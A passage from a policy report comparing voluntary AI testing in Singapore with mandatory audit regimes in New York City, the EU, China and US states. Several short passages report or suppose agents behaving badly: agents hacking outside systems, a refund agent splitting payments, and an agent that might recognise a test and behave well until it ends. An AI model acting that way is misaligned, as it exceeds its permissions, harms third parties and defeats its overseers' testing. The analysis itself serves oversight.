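The main pilot report also does not give the number of companies that fixed a fault, delayed a launch or withdrew a product. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, so holding one back would in most cases have meant withdrawing it from people who were using it, which is presumably harder than postponing a launch.

Sometimes a company wants to fix a fault but can't tell where it is. ST Engineering, a defence and engineering group, had AIDX test a tool that analyses possible misinformation. AIDX ran the same tests with two different safety filters, which is a sensible way to choose between them. But when the tool refused to answer or returned nothing, AIDX couldn't always tell whether the model, the filter or the rest of the application was responsible, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AGILTrust*.

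Voluntary pledges provide some further evidence on whether companies do what they promise. In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight commitments to the White House, including internal and external security testing before release. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

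A low score in that study may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, so 52% is not an estimate of how often companies keep their promises. The study also covered famous companies that had made public promises to a government. A shop that downloads a toolkit has made no such promise, so I expect its follow-through to depend more on its own interests. It will want to fix a chatbot that misquotes refund periods because it has to deal with the angry customers. It has less reason to make an expensive repair when the harm falls on somebody else.

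### Whether companies publish bad results

Under the sandbox's rules, test results stay confidential to the company and its tester. Regulators see them only if a participant asks and the regulator agrees. Companies must publish a case study, but the AI Verify Foundation says it should contain limited details and "not actual test results".

The case studies follow this rule closely. AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) includes a chart comparing Fourtitude's chatbot with its underlying model, but labels the chart a "disguised" illustration of the results. AIDX also planned to delete the test data and results when the project ended, which would make later comparison difficult.

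Some large developers published unfavourable findings in 2026. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents, and OpenAI disclosed errors in its forecasts of misbehaviour. But the developers mostly chose what to release, and the victims of a hack might have made it public anyway.

Some companies would refuse to take part if a bad score could reach the newspapers, and testers worry that publishing their methods or an application's architecture would help attackers. Confidentiality may therefore bring more of the risky systems into testing while weakening the pressure to fix them. The Foundation could ask each company to publish how many serious faults the tester found and how many it had fixed three months later. That would reveal much less to attackers than a list of prompts, and would provide the missing evidence on the third premise.

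### The missing measurement of harm

The pilot report has no figures on harm before and after testing, and no comparison group of similar untested applications. The pilot therefore does not directly support the fourth premise, though the report was never meant to provide such evidence.

Comparing an application before and after its test would not be enough to show that the test reduced harm. If a hospital's summaries improved over six months, the cause might be the test, a better model from the supplier, or staff learning to write clearer reports.

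A randomised trial, like the one in Gujarat, could separate these. The Foundation could take 60 willing companies, test half immediately and the other half a year later, and have independent reviewers read a random sample of real conversations from both groups during that year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful or seriously wrong answers from 2% to 1.5%, the reviewers would need about 11,000 conversations from each group. In practice they would need more, because conversations with the same chatbot tend to go wrong in similar ways.

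The trial would be expensive but feasible for common faults. It wouldn't work for a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations. It would also measure the effect only on companies that volunteer, so it couldn't resolve the objection about careless ones.

### How testing could increase harm

Testing could increase harm if people trust a system more than the results justify. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They reviewed recent exercises and research, and found that red teaming varied widely in its purpose, in what people tested and in the decisions that followed. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

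The sandbox is open to a similar objection. It lets companies showcase their efforts, and publishes a case study that names the company but gives no score. A customer might take the case study as a sign that the application did well, although it could look much the same if the application had done badly. Many customers will never read the OECD's description, which makes clear that the sandbox gives no regulatory approval.

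A published score can mislead too. AIDX tested a health information chatbot from Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, and rated its replies from 1 (full compliance with an inappropriate request) to 5 (a refusal that redirects the user to something safe). AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 out of 5 could still hide critical risks. If 488 of 500 equally weighted replies got a 5 and the other 12 got a 1, the average would still be 4.9. In AIDX's example of a 1, the chatbot explains how to get drunk quickly by drinking vodka on an empty stomach.

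The risk is greatest when a test result is used to justify removing another safeguard. Changi General Hospital wanted its application to work at scale without a person verifying every summary. Even if a test of 100 summaries found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the hospital stopped checking summaries because of such a result, patients could be worse off than if the application were untested but a doctor checked every summary. There is no indication that the hospital has done this, and SoftServe recommended keeping an expert involved.

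More use can also cancel out a modest improvement. In the invented example, testing reduced harm by 9%. If news of the tests led people to use these applications 10% more, total harm would return to about its original level (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1), though the extra use would presumably bring benefits too.

The pilot didn't study what customers or staff believed after a test, so we don't know how often testing creates false assurance. The objection seems right about how testing could backfire, but it doesn't show that testing usually does.

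### Ordinary faults and new skills

Defenders of toolkits can reply that a test can be useful without certifying anything. If a shop tests its chatbot and finds that it states the wrong refund period before 1,000 customers see the error, the shop benefits whether or not anyone publishes a score.

Testing often takes a modest amount of work, and many pilot projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. The table gives the reported effort for six tests, the last two from the sandbox. One of the six is a test of FinMate, the money-laundering assistant, and its figure comes from AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025).

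| Application | What the tester used | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital report summaries | About 100 past reports | About 30 hours |
| AskMax, adversarial part | About 27,000 prompts | About 100 hours, plus a week for the chatbot's developer |
| FinMate | 400 case summaries and 300 questions | About 150 hours |
| HealthHub assistant | About 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial ones | About four weeks, with US$221 of computing |
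| JobStreet | About 1,000 profiles for accuracy and 5,000 for bias | 44 working days |
| AGILTrust | The same prompts with two safety filters | 47 days |

Testing mostly takes people's time. A small company might accept 30 hours of work but not 44 working days. Free software helps with running prompts and scoring replies, but much less with deciding what a good answer is.

Testing also seems to build skills. In its account of the JobStreet test, the AI Verify Foundation argues that companies can reuse test environments and prompt templates, which makes the next test cheaper. Three organisations from the pilot, Changi General Hospital, NCS and Fourtitude, returned to have chatbots tested in the sandbox. They may have returned partly for the publicity, but they probably would not have spent the time again if they had found the first test useless.

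It's less clear how much these programmes add to what companies would have done anyway. The hospital already had a way of scoring its summaries, and JobStreet's owner, SEEK, already ran internal evaluations. Organisations like these benefit only as far as the programme improves on their own tests. The benefit could be larger for a company that would otherwise launch without testing, but such companies are the least likely to volunteer.

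### Severe misuse and loss of control

The four premises are most plausible for everyday application faults. These faults are common enough that a few hundred prompts can find them, and the company that causes them usually suffers some of the damage. Users also complain about them, which gives the company another chance to notice. Everyday faults can still be serious. A wrong dose from a clinical chatbot, for example, could kill a patient, and a test with questions written by doctors might well catch the error.

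The case that voluntary testing reduces harm is much weaker for severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. The sandbox tests applications, not the foundation models they run on. If an appliance shop's filters stop its chatbot from discussing pathogens, an attacker can use another product built on the same model, or download an open model and remove its safeguards. The filters protect the shop but may hardly reduce total harm. Only the model's developer could reduce the risk across all the products built on it, and it would need specialist tests that the Starter Kits don't contain.

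Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, is even further from what the pilot covered. Only three of the 17 applications used a model to direct an agent's steps. A capable agent might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over, in which case the tester would report no problems for the company to fix.

Singapore's October 2026 kit for agents narrows this gap a little, since its checks on permissions could catch a refund agent that splits payments. They are much less likely to catch an agent that hides what it is doing, or one that an AI company uses only internally.

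## Laws that require testing or audits and what they have produced

Laws can require testing from the companies least likely to volunteer for it. New York City, the European Union and China already require some companies to test their systems or have someone else examine them. New York City's law covers hiring software, and the EU's older law covers large online platforms. Both have been in force long enough to show what mandatory audits produce, although neither was written for generative AI.

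### New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which was enacted in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for a job or promotion. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and must post the results on its website. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool, what the tool evaluates and how to ask for an alternative.

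The auditor compares groups' selection rates using the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that the audits cover only race and gender. They wouldn't reveal that a tool rejects older applicants, or that it is bad at picking people who can do the job.

The law also sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 60%, far below 80%, the four-fifths threshold, and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The city relies on publicity to make employers uncomfortable.

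Cen and Alur note that the law and its rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out some past data, such as a particular period, if the employer discloses this.

The bigger problem is that few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13, but could not establish how many of the others had broken the law. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the final version of the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that decides its recruiters make the real decisions posts nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is ignoring the law.

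A wider search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had similar results. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. Nobody measured how biased those employers' recruiters were, so it is unclear whether avoiding the tools made hiring fairer.

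Enforcement has relied on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that software played a part in the rejection. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Penalties start at $500, according to Employsome, so employers risked little even if the department detected a violation.

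DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in effect in August 2026, and the city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Illinois instead amended its law, effective January 2026, to forbid discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). These rules don't depend on anyone posting an audit, but a rejected applicant still has to find out that the discrimination happened.

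### Yearly audits of very large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take steps to reduce them. At least once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act. The company hires the auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its own audit, pays for the work. The factories in Gujarat also hired and paid their own auditors before the trial changed that arrangement.

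On paper, DSA auditors have better access than METR had at Anthropic. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that a platform must give its auditor all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. The platform must then publish the report, but it may redact sensitive passages. If the auditor's opinion isn't positive, the auditor must recommend ways to comply in the report, and the platform publishes a response.

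A bad audit carries no penalty in itself. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover if it finds, after its own investigation, that the platform has broken the law.

Platforms published the first round of audit reports in late 2024 and the second a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they are perceived.

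| Auditors' opinions on individual obligations | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative opinions almost halved, but the percentages in each column exclude obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. Those were often ones the Commission was already investigating, where a negative finding was presumably more likely than usual.

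The overall opinions look far worse because one failed obligation is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a reader learns very little from hearing only that a platform "failed" its audit. In the second round, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations. The most common failure concerned a fairly mundane obligation, which was to promptly tell people what the platform had decided about content they had reported and how they could contest the decision. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this in 43% of the reports.

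### What the DSA auditors left out

Holznagel read most of the first-round audit reports and found that the auditors had made little use of their access. Ernst & Young (EY), which audited Facebook, gave no conclusion on 14 provisions of the Digital Services Act, arguing that the Commission's investigations might turn up evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for withholding conclusions for this reason, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice to guidance from an industry group of accounting firms and suspects that the firms feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

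The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Where the Act uses a vague word, EY copied out the legal text and added Meta's own definition if it had one. Facebook, for example, defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. This let the company set a standard that the law was supposed to supply. In the auditors' defence, the duties were new and no settled benchmarks existed, as Albert acknowledges.

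The tests were limited. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that a confirmation was sent. Holznagel saw no sign of large-scale testing, such as submitting many reports and measuring how the platform handled them. For the duty to assess risks, auditors mostly checked that the platform had followed a documented procedure and rarely examined whether its conclusions were right.

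The audits were weakest on recommendation algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. KPMG later counted no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round of audits. Those opinions cover duties such as explaining the main factors behind recommendations and offering an option without profiling, so they are little evidence of whether the algorithms cause harm.

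X, formerly Twitter, shows how a platform can escape a critical auditor. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only firm in the first round to give negative opinions on how a platform managed its risks. FTI reported, for example, that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that they might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. It then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG counted no negative opinions on any of X's individual obligations in the second round. Real improvements may explain some of that change, but on risk management the main change was the auditor.

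A platform can also accept a bad audit without changing its practices. The third round of reports began to appear in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning but could only record its disagreement.

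The penalties so far have come from the Commission's own investigations. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, and has since fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor gave no opinion on how the company managed its risks, because the Commission was investigating. Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, about a year and a half after it came under the strictest rules. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission set out a preliminary case against Temu in November 2026, partly because test reports on products sold there often go unchecked.

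These audits will soon cover generative AI. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). If ChatGPT follows the pattern of platforms designated in 2024, its first audit report will come out in late 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million users in the EU. They expect many of the questions this raises to be settled only as the Commission supervises the service. One difficulty is that a user can move from a web search to a private conversation about self-harm without leaving the page.

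### The EU AI Act and the largest models

The AI Act treats models and finished systems differently. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if it is very capable and its failures could do damage across the EU. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

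The Code of Practice, not the Act itself, calls for outside evaluation. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, as published in July 2025, signatories test the model themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when a developer can show that the new model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, and when it searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do this work.

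Signing is voluntary and gives signatories limited legal protection. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act*, only a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

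The power to evaluate is the most important of these powers for testing. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and can request access to a model through an interface or to its source code. Anthropic was able to drop a topic from METR's assessment partway through, but the Commission can fine any developer that refuses it access.

It is less clear whether the Commission has enough people to use the power. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That could be enough, since METR's team at Anthropic was far smaller, but METR was mostly answering one question about one company, while the unit has to cover several kinds of risk in every large developer's models.

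The EU's enforcement record is only four months long. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. There seems to be no public record yet of the Commission fining a model developer under the Act or publishing its own evaluation of a model.

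### High-risk systems, self-assessment and delay

The AI Act's other main testing duty covers "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit. Before selling one, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the legal requirements, which include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records and allowing for human oversight.

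For most systems in the sensitive areas, the provider does this assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside body is involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval. National authorities can check the paperwork later.

An employer in New York must hire an outsider to check a hiring tool for bias, while in the EU the tool's maker will be able to assess it alone. The EU duties cover much more than the ratio of selection rates checked in New York, but a company that wants to do as little as possible may find them easier to satisfy.

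None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in mid-2026 and moved the deadlines back:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Without standards, a company assessing its own product has to guess what counts as "suitable data" or enough accuracy. DSA auditors had the same problem with "timely".

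National authorities were late as well. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be, although the deadline was August 2025. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the EU's delay for a different reason. She thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU gave itself more time instead of fixing this.

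If the appliance shop started selling in Europe, its chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. The main rule affecting the shop, in force since August 2026, would be that customers must know they are talking to a machine.

### China's compulsory question bank

China's 2023 interim measures require a company whose generative AI service could shape public opinion to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening the service to the public. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the technical requirements as supporting documents for those measures.

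The current requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so compliance is formally optional. But it exists partly to support the filing process, and Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, says services must meet the standard's thresholds when they file. A company that wants permission to launch therefore has a strong reason to treat them as compulsory.

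The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out the test. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out unacceptable answers, covering 31 types of risk, and updates it at least once a month. Testers run two checks, each on at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the bank. People judge the answers in one check, and software that looks for keywords or classifies text is used in the other. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each check.

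Two smaller tests look at refusals. One uses questions that the model should refuse, and the other uses questions that it should answer.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Wrong responses that can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Content, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
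| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Because of the last test, a chatbot that refused everything would fail, unlike in Moonshot's data disclosure test.

The Chinese test's questions, like those in GovTech's Litmus, are meant to provoke bad answers, so its allowance of 100 unacceptable answers is less generous than it looks. Litmus has a higher default threshold but tests the whole application, whereas the Chinese test covers the model's output before any filtering. The Chinese standard separately requires providers to screen what users type.

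The more serious weakness is that the 90% is an average over all the risks. The standard requires only 20 questions on some risks, including breaches of personal information. If the bank holds 2,000 questions, a random draw of 1,000 would include about ten of those 20. A model could reveal personal information in all ten answers and lose one percentage point. If the bank held the minimum number of questions on each of the seven listed risks to other people's rights, such as defamation, harm to health and invasion of privacy, a model could fail them all and still score about 93%. The content test lacks the kind of hard gate that IMDA recommends, which would prevent this.

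Providers could also train their models on the test questions. The standard's examples of acceptable safety measures include using a bank of test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. The assessment procedure doesn't tell providers to keep separate questions for the final test, although the monthly updates would help if the new questions are different enough.

The test is partly political. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". It starts with incitement to subvert state power and also includes terrorism, violence and pornography. The questions that a model must not refuse to answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A high score is therefore evidence of both compliance with Chinese content rules and safety in AILuminate's sense, and readers can't separate the two without the results for each risk.

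The standard requires much more than testing with prompts. Assessors also need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They read training records and security logs, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data, and 96% of them must be acceptable. A provider may not use a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Few voluntary toolkits include questions about training data, and a company that rents its model couldn't answer them.

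The standard is written for providers to assess themselves, and for regulators and outside testing bodies to use as a reference. A service that can't complete the filing can't lawfully open to the public, a heavier consequence than any in New York. The authorities publish lists of services that have filed but not their scores, so outsiders can't tell how many failed, how often providers retested or whether harm fell. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

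### California and New York State

Two American states regulate the developers of the most advanced models, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

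New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar safety and reporting duties. It takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to GLACIS.

Neither law makes a developer hire an outside auditor. Under SB 53, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state can, however, penalise false statements about catastrophic risk.

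### The regimes compared

The New York City, DSA and Chinese regimes each fall short of the four conditions for an audit in a different way. New York City requires an independent examiner but sets no standard to pass. DSA auditors have access and a law to apply, but the platform they audit can replace them. China attaches a real consequence to the result but lets providers write and run the test. An evaluation by the Commission under the AI Act could meet all four conditions, but there is none to examine yet.

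| Law | What it requires | Who examines | Access | After a bad result | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit of hiring tools | Independent auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Left to the auditor to arrange | Employer publishes it and may keep using the tool | Reports from 18 of 391 employers; weak enforcement |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly audit of very large platforms | Firm that the platform chooses and pays | All relevant data, including on algorithms | Recommendations; the Commission may investigate and fine up to 6% of turnover | Two full rounds, a third appearing; auditors skip contested duties |
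| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluation and reduction of risks | Developer, plus outsiders under the voluntary Code; the Commission if it chooses | Commission can demand documents, model access and source code | Orders, fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or recall | First information requests in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Conformity assessment before sale | Usually the provider itself | Full, since it is the provider's own system | Provider must fix the system before selling it | None until December 2027 |
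| China, 2023 measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Security assessment and filing before public release | Provider, with review by the authorities | Raw model output, training data, logs and staff | No lawful public launch | Lists of filed services, but no scores |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | No outside examiner required | None guaranteed to outsiders | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | California's began in January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027 |

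## The arguments for voluntary toolkits and for mandatory audits

Both sides can cite the weak record of existing mandates. Supporters of voluntary toolkits can argue that governments legislated before anybody knew how to test AI well, while supporters of mandatory audits can argue that the laws failed because they let companies pick their own auditors or ignore the rules. Whom a rule would cover also matters, because an appliance shop with a chatbot poses very different risks from a developer of frontier models.

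### The case for voluntary toolkits

Singapore mainly argues that the science is too new to write into law. Young (2026), in *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, quotes Teo as saying in July that the risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood", so the government has to learn from its partners' experience. A law passed that month might have required tests of a chatbot's replies, which would miss an agent that splits a refund in two.

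Weak tests also do more damage once a failed test has legal consequences. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that the best available test flags seven of those and nine of the 90 safe ones. Developers who run the test privately can investigate all 16 flagged models. A regulator that had to block every flagged model would block nine safe models and seven dangerous ones, and would still let three dangerous ones through.

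But the test would miss the same three models if the developer ran it voluntarily. Much of what a law could require doesn't depend on the test. A company can keep logs, report incidents and let an examiner interview its staff even if nobody knows how to measure a model's honesty. So the fact that the science is young is a good reason not to write a particular test and pass mark into a statute, but not a good reason to require nothing. Teo (2025) herself, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at HLP (AI)*, called for testing frameworks before companies deploy systems at scale, "because it may be too late to address the risks by then".

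Supporters also point out that an agency can revise a toolkit in months. IMDA's kit for agents came out nine months after its kit for chatbots, whereas the EU had to amend the AI Act just to move its deadlines. But agencies don't always move that quickly. Singapore had no official software for testing language models until 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Moonshot's default judges still date from spring 2024. A law can also let a regulator update the testing method, so this argument is mostly about where to set out the details of the method.

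Cost is a more serious concern for small firms. The software is free, but testing can take weeks, and a compulsory outside audit would add a fee. Legislators can exempt small firms, as New York State's RAISE Act does. An exemption works for frontier models, which few small firms can build, but works less well in medicine, where a three-person startup can sell a chatbot that recommends doses. Helping the startup pay for a test would protect its patients better than exempting it.

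Singapore also hopes companies will be able to test an agent once and comply globally, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore will take a proactive, practical and collaborative approach to agentic AI*. This would help small exporters most. In April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, a trade agency, proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. A shared method would save some work, but regulators could still disagree about which answers are acceptable. For example, the appliance shop could reuse its leak test in China, but not its content test.

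The last argument is that companies tell a partner more than they would tell an inspector. In April 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that UK AISI worked closely with AI companies and had tested more than 30 of their models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is a lot of access to get through cooperation. But a company that cooperates voluntarily can also stop, as Anthropic did when it dropped a topic from METR's assessment.

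A developer can also be slow to report bad news. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health system in June 2026. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and alerted the Australian authorities only weeks later. When a Singaporean MP asked whether developers had to notify local authorities promptly, Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility. In the answer AsiaOne reports, he cited no such duty but said the government would keep reviewing its incident-reporting rules.

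Governments can use both compulsion and cooperation. In American aviation, for example, operators must report accidents. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report mistakes to NASA in confidence, and those who do so promptly usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

The heads of AI companies have supported both sides. A *Straits Times* headline quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as "confident" that the industry can police AI safety. But in September 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower development and more government oversight, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026).

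### The case for mandatory audits

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Their letter, ARI (2026), acknowledges that AI companies' voluntary commitments to transparency are a step forward, but objects that these commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups want mandatory, independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government.

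One argument for mandatory audits is that the riskiest companies opt out of voluntary testing. A law can reach them only if it is enforced, and New York City has barely enforced its bias audit requirement. A duty to test also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026) reports Teo's point that malicious users can bypass safeguards such as pre-release testing by turning to open models. Mandatory audits are therefore better suited to careless companies than to criminals. Regulators can easily find hospitals, large employers and frontier developers.

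Supporters of mandates also object that companies choose tests that make them look good. A company that tests voluntarily decides which risks to test and what score counts as a pass, and it can keep the scores private. A law could take those choices away, though the EU and Chinese rules leave some of them with the company. A law modeled on the Gujarat trial would have someone other than the company assign and pay the auditor.

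Research on audits supports this more demanding kind of mandate over a law that only requires companies to buy an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on how the surrounding institutions work. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some of them led to accountability.

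The best argument for mandatory audits is that only the law can force a company to give access or stop a release. A card processor can refuse to connect the shop's refund tool and a hospital can refuse to buy a chatbot, but neither can make a frontier developer open its logs or stop using a dangerous model internally. A regulator with these powers would still need enough skilled staff, and it would sometimes be wrong. In the invented example, the regulator would do better to order further tests on the 16 flagged models than to block them all at once.

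### The bills before the US Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the federal government such powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of 4 December 2026.

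| Proposal | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

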